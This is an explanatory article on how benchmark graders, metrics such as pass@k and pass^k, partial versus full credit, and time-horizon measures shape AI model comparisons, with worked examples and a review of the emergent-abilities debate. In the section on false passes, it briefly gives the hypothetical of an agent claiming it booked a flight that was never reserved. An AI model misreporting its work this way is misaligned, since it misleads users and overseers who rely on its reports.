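# How benchmark objectives and graders shape measured differences between AI models, and whether gains carry over to real tasks

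## How a benchmark turns a model's output into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, used to compare AI models. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, trace the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that supported a levelling rod and gave surveyors a reference point for heights. The practice took hold in AI in the late 1980s. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had for years funded researchers who made large promises about translation and object recognition, and it wanted to know whether anything was improving. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, DARPA published the data for one concrete problem, let researchers build models for it, and measured the results on data the models had not seen. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*,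 reduces the method to splitting the data in two, allowing anything on the training half, and ranking the models on the test half.

Those rankings also matter outside research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recalls how a poor result on DARPA's first speech benchmark in 1987 helped dry up funding for the field, and how one result on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 brought it back. Developers now put selected scores in the press releases and system cards for each new model (Baack et al., 2026). Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. They also expect benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models the European Union's AI Act treats as a systemic risk, a classification that carries legal duties. NIST's *Towards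 Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, lists procurement among the decisions that evaluation reports inform. Forecasters also extrapolate from past scores to estimate when models will gain a capability.

### From task text to verdict

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 school arithmetic problems, one item could be: "A school buys 15 boxes of 12 pens and gives 7 pens to each of 23 pupils. How many pens remain?" The answer is 19.

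The item about pens stands in for a construct, the ability that the benchmark's makers want to measure but no one can observe directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use GSM8K, a real benchmark of the same type, to illustrate the parts of a benchmark. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and an answer passes if it exactly matches the reference.

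That last part is the success criterion, the rule for what counts as doing an item well. For the pens it might be "the final number is 19". It could also require sound working, give some credit for reaching 180 and 161 before a slip in the subtraction, or treat a wrong number as worse than a blank. Someone has to choose among these rules, because arithmetic doesn't determine which is right, and the choice can have odd results. The ImageNet challenge accepted a response if the correct label was among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model could get full marks by guessing that breed plus a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan. A model that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and some street furniture would fail, although its guesses make more sense for a photograph of a dog in a street.

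Software called the harness sends the item's text to the model with added instructions ("end with a single number"), fixes settings such as how long the model may reason, supplies any tools, and collects the response. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 harnesses, describes the benchmark as the "what" of an evaluation and the harness as the "how". When the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, the software that runs it is usually called a scaffold and has a much larger role. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and scaffold together.

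So two scores on the same benchmark may come from rather different tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, argues in *Why benchmarking is hard* that differences in set-up and access make any two scores on one benchmark hard to compare. It found that the largest source of errors was bugs and instability at the services through which evaluators reach the models. Such faults are easy to miss. Zhao and colleagues note that ordinary software often crashes when it breaks, whereas a broken harness may only shift a score slightly. About 8% of the 16,560 problem reports they classified concerned code that ran without reporting an error but produced wrong results.

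Suppose the harness works and the model correctly responds that the school has 180 pens and hands out 161, which leaves 19, more than a full box of 12. The harness still has to extract the answer from that sentence. If its rule is to take the last number, it will extract 12. A stricter rule that looks for "Answer:" will find nothing. Either way, the harness will mark the correct answer wrong.

The grader then applies the success criterion to the response. It can be an answer key, a program, a set of tests, a language model or a person. The pens question needs only an answer key, so the grader compares the number it receives with 19 and returns a pass or a fail. The misread response above is a false fail, which is a correct response that the grader rejects. A false pass is a wrong or incomplete response that the grader accepts. The same last-number rule would produce a false pass if a model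 hedged with "18, or possibly 19".

False passes can be more serious with agents. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. A grader that reads only the agent's final message will pass it, missing a failure that a database query would catch.

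Many tasks have no answer key or database to check against. A good contract summary can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Evaluators often use one anyway, as a model judge. Anthropic's comparison of the options lists their trade-offs. Program graders are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they reject valid answers in forms their programmers didn't foresee. Model judges can grade free text, but their verdicts vary from run to run and someone has to calibrate them against human graders. Human graders are the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

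The choice of grader can also affect what a benchmark measures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that deciding to automate grading pulls evaluators towards abilities that machines can score easily. School arithmetic is one such ability. How well a model explains arithmetic to a confused child is harder to grade, but probably matters more to a company that sells tutoring software.

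### From verdicts to a ranking

A metric is the formula that turns graded responses into a reported number. The commonest is the plain average. Write g for the grader's verdict on an item, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail; then, for n items,

score = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Two hypothetical models, A and B, take the benchmark of 100 arithmetic problems. Each gets one attempt at each problem under the same harness. An answer earns full marks if the final number is right and none otherwise. A gets 64 problems right and B gets 60, so they score 64% and 60%, and A ranks above B on the leaderboard.

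The averages don't show which problems each model solved. A may have solved all 60 of the problems B solved, plus four more. Or they may have only 24 solved problems in common, with A alone solving 40 and B alone solving 36. In that case the models are quite different, and someone whose work resembles those 36 problems would be better off with B. The averages also don't show how the models failed. Some of B's 40 failures may be blank answers, some may be wrong because of a single slip, and some may be correct answers that the harness misread. The ranking also omits the size of the gap, since A would rank the same with 61 passes as with 90.

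Other metrics preserve different information. The International Network's guidance suggests using an average to measure typical performance and a worst-case figure to assess risk. Neither summary is right for every purpose. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, concludes that whoever publishes a score should keep as much detail as later users will need, because those users cannot recover the differences that an average has merged.

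### What people take a gap to mean

When model A scores 64 and model B scores 60, people draw conclusions of very different strength. The most cautious is that A scored higher on this test. A stronger one is that A is better at this kind of task. The strongest is that A will do better in use, such as in a product that checks invoices.

Educational testing uses a similar sequence of inferences. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) summarises the measurement theorist Michael Kane's version, in which anyone who uses a test score makes at least three inferences: from the response to a score (scoring), from the score to performance on similar questions (generalization), and from there to performance outside the test (extrapolation). If evidence for an early inference is missing, the later ones are unsupported.

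Saying that A scored higher on this test requires a sound record and a like-for-like comparison. The International Network's guidance calls for always using the same grader and criteria for every model, but it is more flexible about prompts and settings. The prompt should stay fixed if the aim is to see how both models handle that particular prompt. If the aim is to see what each model can do, the evaluator may have to tune the instructions for each, because a prompt that happens to suit A may reveal little about B. Both tests are reasonable, and they can give different score gaps. A model's responses also vary between runs, so the 64 and the 60 describe only one run, and a second might well produce 62 and 61.

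To conclude that A is better at this kind of task, one needs the 100 items to represent similar items outside the benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice on the agency's statistical guidance, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions from which they came. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty to the generalized estimate. In the notation above, the score then estimates the expected value of g for an item drawn at random from that universe.

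According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the estimate is good if the items are independent of the model, the items are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in a model's training data, breaks the first condition. The conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, so a benchmark that narrowly misses one may still be informative, usually with a wider margin of error.

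Even if all these assumptions hold, the result applies only to similarly made problems. "This kind of task" usually means something broader, such as mathematical reasoning, and a claim about that also requires construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that borrow questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on them wouldn't predict success with larger numbers.

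Reynolds connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction, which is that any set of observations fits several generalisations equally well, and these can disagree about the next case. The scores of A and B fit both "A reasons better over several steps" and "A is better at school problems with two multiplications and a subtraction". Another thousand items from the same template would fit both descriptions as well as the first hundred did. Only items that differ in a way that matters, perhaps by including an irrelevant fact or leaving a step unstated, could distinguish between the two descriptions.

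The claim that A will do better in use depends on transfer, which means that a gain on a benchmark carries over to other tasks, above all to real work. Reynolds counts four separate objects in a typical argument from score to use: the model's responses on the benchmark, the output of a product built around the model, the work after a person has reviewed it, and the consequences of relying on that work. A score is evidence about the benchmark responses alone. Separate studies may cover the other three, but good evidence at each step doesn't automatically support the whole argument, because the studies may have tested different systems or users, or measured different results. A law firm might show convincingly that its lawyers do well with an AI research tool on their own cases, which would be a good reason to use the tool regardless of the underlying model's benchmark score.

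In the invoice product, the model reads scanned documents instead of tidy paragraphs that contain every number, and a clerk checks its output. Suppose B's mistakes are obvious and the clerk catches nearly all of them, while A makes fewer mistakes but they look plausible and the clerk misses them. The company would then send out fewer wrong payments with B, the model with the lower score. Even if A were better at the whole job, the decision to buy it would depend on more than accuracy. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat that decision as a further inference with its own conditions, one of which is that the rule for choosing reflects how much the chooser values each outcome. For the invoice company, that includes the price of running A and the cost of a wrong payment.

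## Setting the success criterion: full marks only, or partial credit

The question about pens takes three calculations. An answer key that checks only the final number gives zero both to a model that makes a mistake in the last subtraction and to one that never understood the question. That rule may suit a school that wants to know how many pens it has, but it also changes the size of the gap between two models' scores, and the effect grows as tasks get longer.

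### How full marks stretch a gap

Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and success at one step has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, the chance of getting the first three right is p × p × p, and so on to the end:

P(all L steps right) = p^L

If the grader gives credit for each correct step, a model's expected score is p, its probability of getting a step right, however long the task is. If the grader gives credit only for full marks and the steps are independent, a model with p = 0.90 passes 0.90^10 = 35% of ten-step tasks, and a model with p = 0.95 passes 60%. The gap between the two models is therefore 5 points with partial credit and 25 points with full marks only.

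The amount of stretching depends on how good the models already are.

| Chance of getting each step right | Score with credit per step | Full marks only, 5 steps | Full marks only, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Per-step accuracy rises by 10 points with each row. On ten-step tasks with full marks only, the first increase adds half a point to the score and the last adds 65. (For a small gap, the multiplier is L × p^(L−1), which is about 3.9 at p = 0.9 and 0.02 at p = 0.5.) Full-marks scoring therefore exaggerates differences between strong models and hides differences between weak ones. On a benchmark of 100 such items, a model that gets 60% of steps right would more likely than not pass none, and so score the same as a model with no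 ability at all.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) solves the formula for the length of task a model can finish half the time. Setting p^H = 0.5 gives H = ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 7 steps at a step accuracy of p = 0.90, 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. For someone who needs an agent to complete 500 steps unaided, a score that stretches out these differences is the informative one. A developer who looked only at step accuracy might think that progress had nearly stopped at 99%.

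Real steps aren't independent, though. The same work found that step accuracy changes over the course of a long task and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes. Items also differ in difficulty. If a model gets every step right on half of the ten-step items and has an 80% chance of getting each step right on the other half, its average step accuracy is 90%, but it earns full marks on about 55% of items rather than the 35% the formula predicts. An evaluator therefore can't recover p from a full-marks score, but the formula shows the direction and rough size of the bend. It applies in the same way when a model must succeed on every one of several attempts, as in the metric pass^k.

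### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

This calculation underlies a long dispute about whether AI models acquire abilities suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 family was a prominent example. Safety researchers worried that a larger model might therefore acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

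In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed that the sudden appearance of these abilities came from the metric. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. As models grow, their loss, which measures how little probability they gave to the correct next token, falls smoothly, so the probability of a correct token rises smoothly. But if each token is correct with probability p, and the grader accepts only a perfect match to an answer of L tokens, the score is roughly p^L. Plotted against model size, that score stays nearly flat across the smaller models and then rises sharply.

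They tested this first on arithmetic, with four GPT-3 models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Under exact matching, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped at the larger sizes. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and performance improved steadily with model size instead. When they added enough test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact matching, so its apparent score of zero was partly due to having too few questions.

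The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had claimed on it appeared under just two metrics: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. Both metrics are very common, so some of that concentration would have occurred anyway. A better test is to change the metric while keeping the task and model the same. When Schaeffer and colleagues did this for Google's LaMDA models, replacing the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better.

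Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose in vision models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs improved smoothly with size when judged by average error. When the researchers counted only the images with an error below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect in networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when every character in a set was right. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model. The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, and leaves open that others are real.

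### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues made the most direct challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same body of text and plotted test performance against training loss instead of model size. On eight of twelve datasets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, including the exam benchmark MMLU and the word problems of GSM8K, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The threshold remained when they repeated the analysis for MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, using two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score.

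That seems to contradict the LaMDA result, but a Brier score can improve smoothly just because a model becomes less overconfident. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one at random averages 1.5, while a model that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75, even though neither does better than chance at picking the right answer. Before the threshold, the Brier score did improve in the models that Du and colleagues trained, but it didn't beat 0.75. Some of the smoothness in the LaMDA curves may also have come from a drop in overconfidence.

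In their results, performance climbed gradually once it started to improve. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had defined emergence by two properties, sharpness and unpredictability. This evidence mainly supports unpredictability, because a forecaster can't extrapolate the later rise from flat scores. The loss value of 2.2 has no wider meaning, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens.

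The original sceptics, working with others, have since found limits to their own remedy on multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measures how closely performance on each item tracks the computing power used in training. On the science benchmark ARC Challenge, about 90% of items had a correlation above 0.75 when the measure was the log-probability of the correct answer. The share fell to about 40% when the measure compared that answer with the wrong options. Switching to accuracy weakened the correlation further, and the Brier score did not restore it. The correlation weakens because these measures also depend on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model's probability for the right answer doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 while its probability for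 a tempting wrong answer rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The model has become more likely to produce the right answer, but it now picks the wrong one.

Chance in training offers a third explanation, which doesn't fully support either side. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their data. On additions longer than any in training, models of the same size split into a group that had learned the task and a group that hadn't. The split remained when the researchers measured error on a continuous scale. The probability of learning the task rose gradually with model size, so anyone who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump even though the probability had risen only slightly. A similar split appeared on MMLU when the researchers reset the last layer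 of a half-billion-parameter model 80 times, but the failing group scored near 0%, well below guessing, because those models hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Nobody has run this experiment on large models trained from scratch, because hundreds of repetitions would cost far too much.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks single models as they train and reports sudden, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, none of which depends on a pass mark. The most recent survey of the dispute, by Barez, Wu and colleagues in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have now seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and inside models, but they do not yet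 know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal workings. A jump in an exact-match score is therefore weak evidence of such a change until someone rescores the same outputs with a continuous metric. Some jumps may also have another cause, such as training on the test task.

Rescoring also can't answer the objection that people often need the whole task done. If the correct invoice total is 8,342, edit distance gives the same partial credit for 8,341 and 1,342, although one is off by 1 and the other by 7,000, and an accountant could use neither. Wei, who led the 2022 paper, accepts in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that emergence often appears under strict metrics, which give no partial credit, but doesn't think this debunks it. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which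 metrics will jump, or when, so "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable". This seems right to the extent that people care about the strict metric. A smoother metric helps a forecaster only if it predicts when the strict score will rise.

### Why order is safer than distance

Because p^L always rises when p rises, a model that is better at every step scores higher under either rule. The size of its lead, however, depends on the rule. The two models from the first example score 95% and 90% with credit per step, so one looks about 6% better than the other. With full marks only, they score 60% and 35%, and the same model looks 71% better. Neither percentage measures how much more able the model is. The rule also affects claims about the pace of progress, since a series of equal improvements in p looks like an acceleration under full marks.

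A benchmark that gives partial credit must still choose among many ways to calculate it. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research a topic on the web and present the results, divides each task into checkpoints and each checkpoint into steps. If an agent missed only the last step of a task with checkpoints of 2, 3 and 5 steps, three reasonable measures would give its work different scores. It would score 0 on complete success, 67% on the share of checkpoints fully completed, and 93% on the average share of each checkpoint completed.

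In practice, these choices change agents' scores far more than their rankings. *Messier* (2026) rescored existing agent runs on three benchmarks, giving credit for the fraction of checks passed instead of requiring all of them. Scores rose substantially, but the rank correlations between the old and new scores were 0.975, 1.000 and 0.986, where 1 means an identical order. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, tried 11 other ways to combine the parts of its score. All 11 kept the same top three, and no agent moved more than two places.

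These numbers are reassuring for separating good agents from poor ones, but less so for choosing between the top two, because a rank correlation across a wide range of agents can stay near 1 even when neighbours swap places. Under one of the two model judges in *Bank-World* (2026), for example, Gemini led Opus on average reward with partial credit, 0.571 to 0.566, but Opus had the most full passes. The difference in reward was well within the noise, even with 200 attempts per model.

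Two models can also swap ranks because of a real difference in how they fail. Suppose model C gets nine steps out of ten right on every item, and model D completes half of the items perfectly and gets five steps out of ten on the rest. With credit per step, C wins by 90% to 75%. With full marks only, D wins by 50% to 0. Both results are correct, but you can't tell from either score alone that C makes a small mistake every time while D is either perfect or poor. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a command line, reports both scores from the same checks for this reason. The strict score counts finished workflows, and the weighted average of checks separates near misses from early breakdowns.

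Partial credit for incomplete solutions may not help separate the strongest models. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) examines tasks that have a measurable result, such as how much faster a program runs, and a reference solution supplied by the benchmark's makers. Between 4% and 71% of runs beat the reference, depending on the benchmark. Pass/fail grading ties all the models that reach the reference, and partial credit generally leaves them tied because their remaining differences lie above the pass mark. Extra credit for beating the reference separated them. The averaging method also matters. The official score for SWE-fficiency, a code-speed benchmark, is a harmonic mean, which very low values dominate (the harmonic mean of 10 and 0.1 is about 0.2). It separated the models worst of all the rules tried.

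### Choosing between the two

The choice should depend on what a nearly finished task is worth to the person who will use it. Full marks only is the right rule when that is about as little as a failed task is worth, as with an agent that sends payments with nobody checking, or most work where finding the error takes as long as starting again. If someone will complete the work, partial credit is closer to the real value, provided that each part is weighted by the effort it saves. Nine correct fields out of ten on an invoice save a clerk most of the typing, but only if the clerk can tell which field is wrong. Many jobs need a mixture of the two rules. For example, Bank-World gives partial credit in general but sets the reward to zero when an agent fails a mandatory requirement.

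For forecasting, partial credit can show which models are getting closer to a correct answer when all of them score near zero under the strict rule. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo recommend continuous metrics for this, or a much larger test for those who prefer to keep the strict rule.

If a grader already checks each step, publishing both the partial-credit and full-marks scores takes almost no extra work. Before running any models, though, the evaluator should still say which score decides the ranking. Otherwise, the developer of a model like C will claim to have won on partial credit, and the developer of a model like D will claim to have won on full marks.

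## Setting the success criterion: one attempt, several attempts, or no answer

A model that answers the pens question ten times may write 19 in nine attempts and 18 in the other. Whether it counts as solving the question depends on how many attempts the evaluator runs and how many must be right.

Evaluators mostly use three metrics. Pass@1 is the share of items a model solves in a single attempt, averaged over attempts if there are several. Pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k. If a model solves a particular item with probability p, and its attempts are independent, that item contributes:

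- pass@1 = p
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

The benchmark score is the average of these values over all items. Two models with almost the same pass@1 can therefore score very differently on the other two metrics, depending on how their failures are spread across items. Suppose an erratic model solves every item with probability 0.80, while a consistent model always solves 78% of the items and never solves the rest.

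| Metric | Erratic model | Consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 78% |
| pass@4 | 99.8% | 78% |
| pass^4 | 41% | 78% |

The erratic model is slightly ahead on one attempt, 22 points ahead if only one of four attempts must succeed, and 37 points behind if all four must. A programmer who can run four drafts through a good set of tests and keep one that passes should prefer the erratic model. A company that wants to hand over whole categories of work should probably prefer the consistent one, because a short trial would show which 78% of tasks are safe to delegate, while no trial could find a safe category for the erratic model.

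In practice nobody knows p, so evaluators run n attempts at each item, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. It is tempting to put c/n into the formulas in place of p, but on average this understates pass@k and overstates pass^k. The standard estimator instead works out what share of all the possible sets of k attempts would have counted as a success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

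Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If a model gets one of six attempts right, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@4 is 67%. Substituting 1/6 for p would give 52%. The matching estimator for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). A model that gets five of six attempts right scores 33% on pass^4 with this estimator, but 48% if 5/6 is substituted for p. Two developers could therefore publish pass^4 figures 15 points apart for the same six attempts at an item because they used different formulas.

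### Humanity's First Exam

The largest recent test of this kind of consistency is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which came from Google DeepMind in November. It was designed to measure how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

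Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family starts from a seed question, and the other three prompts change its wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The models had no web search and could not run code. Under the main metric, family pass^4, a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The more lenient family pass@4 requires only that a model can solve the family at least once.

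Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five scored between 96% and 98% on pass@1, and all five reached 100% on family pass@4, the lenient family score. On family pass^4, the strict one, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on family pass^4, according to Faisal, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Across the models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

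The strict metric, family pass^4, kept the same order at the top but widened the gaps between models. On pass@1, Astra led with 97.8%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol with 97.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 96.8%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) gives the same order for family pass^4. About two points separated the top five on pass@1, compared with twelve points on family pass^4. Requiring success across attempts and variants spread the scores out, just as requiring full marks across steps does.

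Even so, the strict scores are higher than pass@1 alone would suggest. If Astra's errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right 0.978^16 = 70% of the time. It scored 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in relatively few families. Astra is therefore closer to the consistent model in the table above than to the erratic one, which helps anyone who can identify the families where it fails.

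Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text and symbols. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, breaks this down further, attributing 31% of wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23% to miscounted objects. Because 79 of the 136 families include an image, someone choosing a model to draft letters would learn more from the 57 text families than from the overall score.

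The way the team chose its questions also limits what we can conclude from the scores. The team kept a seed question only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Rojas concludes that the best model still fails about one in thirteen easy questions, but that is the failure rate for families of 16 answers, built around questions selected because models had already got them wrong. The rate for ordinary easy questions is presumably much lower.

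The filter might also have affected the comparison between companies. Two of the five older models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the filter would have picked up more of Google's and Anthropic's weaknesses than OpenAI's. It is unclear whether this made any real difference to OpenAI's lead.

Human raters also make mistakes on this exam. Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, less than the leading models, even though each seed question had to be answered correctly by at least three of four raters. A person with that accuracy who made errors at random would pass only about 21% of families. Real people's mistakes are surely more clustered than that, but the calculation shows how hard it is to get 16 correct answers in a row.

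### Does reinforcement learning add ability or reliability?

The difference between solving a problem once and solving it every time is also central to a dispute about training. Many of the recent gains in mathematics and code came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of response more likely. This raises pass@1, but it is less clear whether the model learns to solve problems it could not solve before or just becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

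Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare base models with their RLVR-trained versions across several model families, sizes, benchmarks and training algorithms. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. Yue and colleagues conclude that every line of reasoning the trained models used was already present in the base models. On some problems, the base model could still find a correct line of reasoning that the trained model no longer could.

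A made-up example shows how such a crossover happens. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 95% of the items and no chance on the rest. Training raises the chance to 90% on 70% of the items and leaves it at zero on the other 30%.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 16 | 53% | 70% |
| 27 | 71% | 70% |
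| 100 | 94% | 70% |

When k is large, a model can pass by luck. Random guessing on questions with four options will get 99% of them right at least once in 16 attempts. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it still reaches 63% in 1,000 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) therefore proposes a stricter metric, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer) and the answer are correct. The paper concludes that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning, and that plain pass@k fails to show this because it gives full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

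This objection is good where guessing is easy, but weaker for programming problems, since a random program has almost no chance of passing a decent set of tests. The new metric also needs a grader that can tell sound reasoning from unsound, which is much harder than comparing two numbers.

Some evidence suggests that trained models can stay ahead. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their base versions as k rose, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank. But the experiment stopped at k = 16, which may be too early to see a lead disappear. In the example above, the trained model is still 17 points ahead at 16 attempts and loses its lead only at 27.

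The two sides' findings are largely compatible, because training could make the typical attempt sounder and also narrow the range of problems a model can solve with enough tries. All three papers date from 2025, so they can't show whether longer and larger training runs since then have added new abilities.

Someone choosing between the two models for ordinary use doesn't need to settle where the trained model's skill came from. If they take the first response, the trained model is far better. The base model's 94% at 100 attempts is useful only to someone who can easily and reliably pick out the five or so correct responses from the 95 wrong ones. Formal proof checkers make that possible in mathematics, but a person asking for medical advice has no comparable tool.

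### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

An evaluator can also fix the required success rate and measure how hard a task the model can do at that rate. The best-known measure of this kind is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert.

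METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped logistic curve relating the agent's probability of success to the time people took. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% probability of success, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it gives 80%.

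The distance between the two depends on how steeply the curve falls. Write H₅₀ for the 50% horizon, t for the human time and b for the steepness. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve and the 80% horizon are:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H₅₀)^b)

H₈₀ = H₅₀ / 4^(1/b)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope b is 1, and about a tenth when b is 0.6. For a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 80% horizon would be just under 7 hours in the first case and about 2 hours 40 minutes in the second.

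The choice of threshold can also reverse a ranking. A model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. Another with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. The first model completes more of the long tasks but fails more of the short ones.

Claims about the pace of progress are safer, because METR finds very similar trends at both thresholds. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that capabilities are still rising fast but are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. The level of the 80% horizon is less certain. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon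 results* (2026), also from METR, suggests that METR's 80% figures should perhaps be about 20% higher, though anything from no increase to a 50% increase remains possible.

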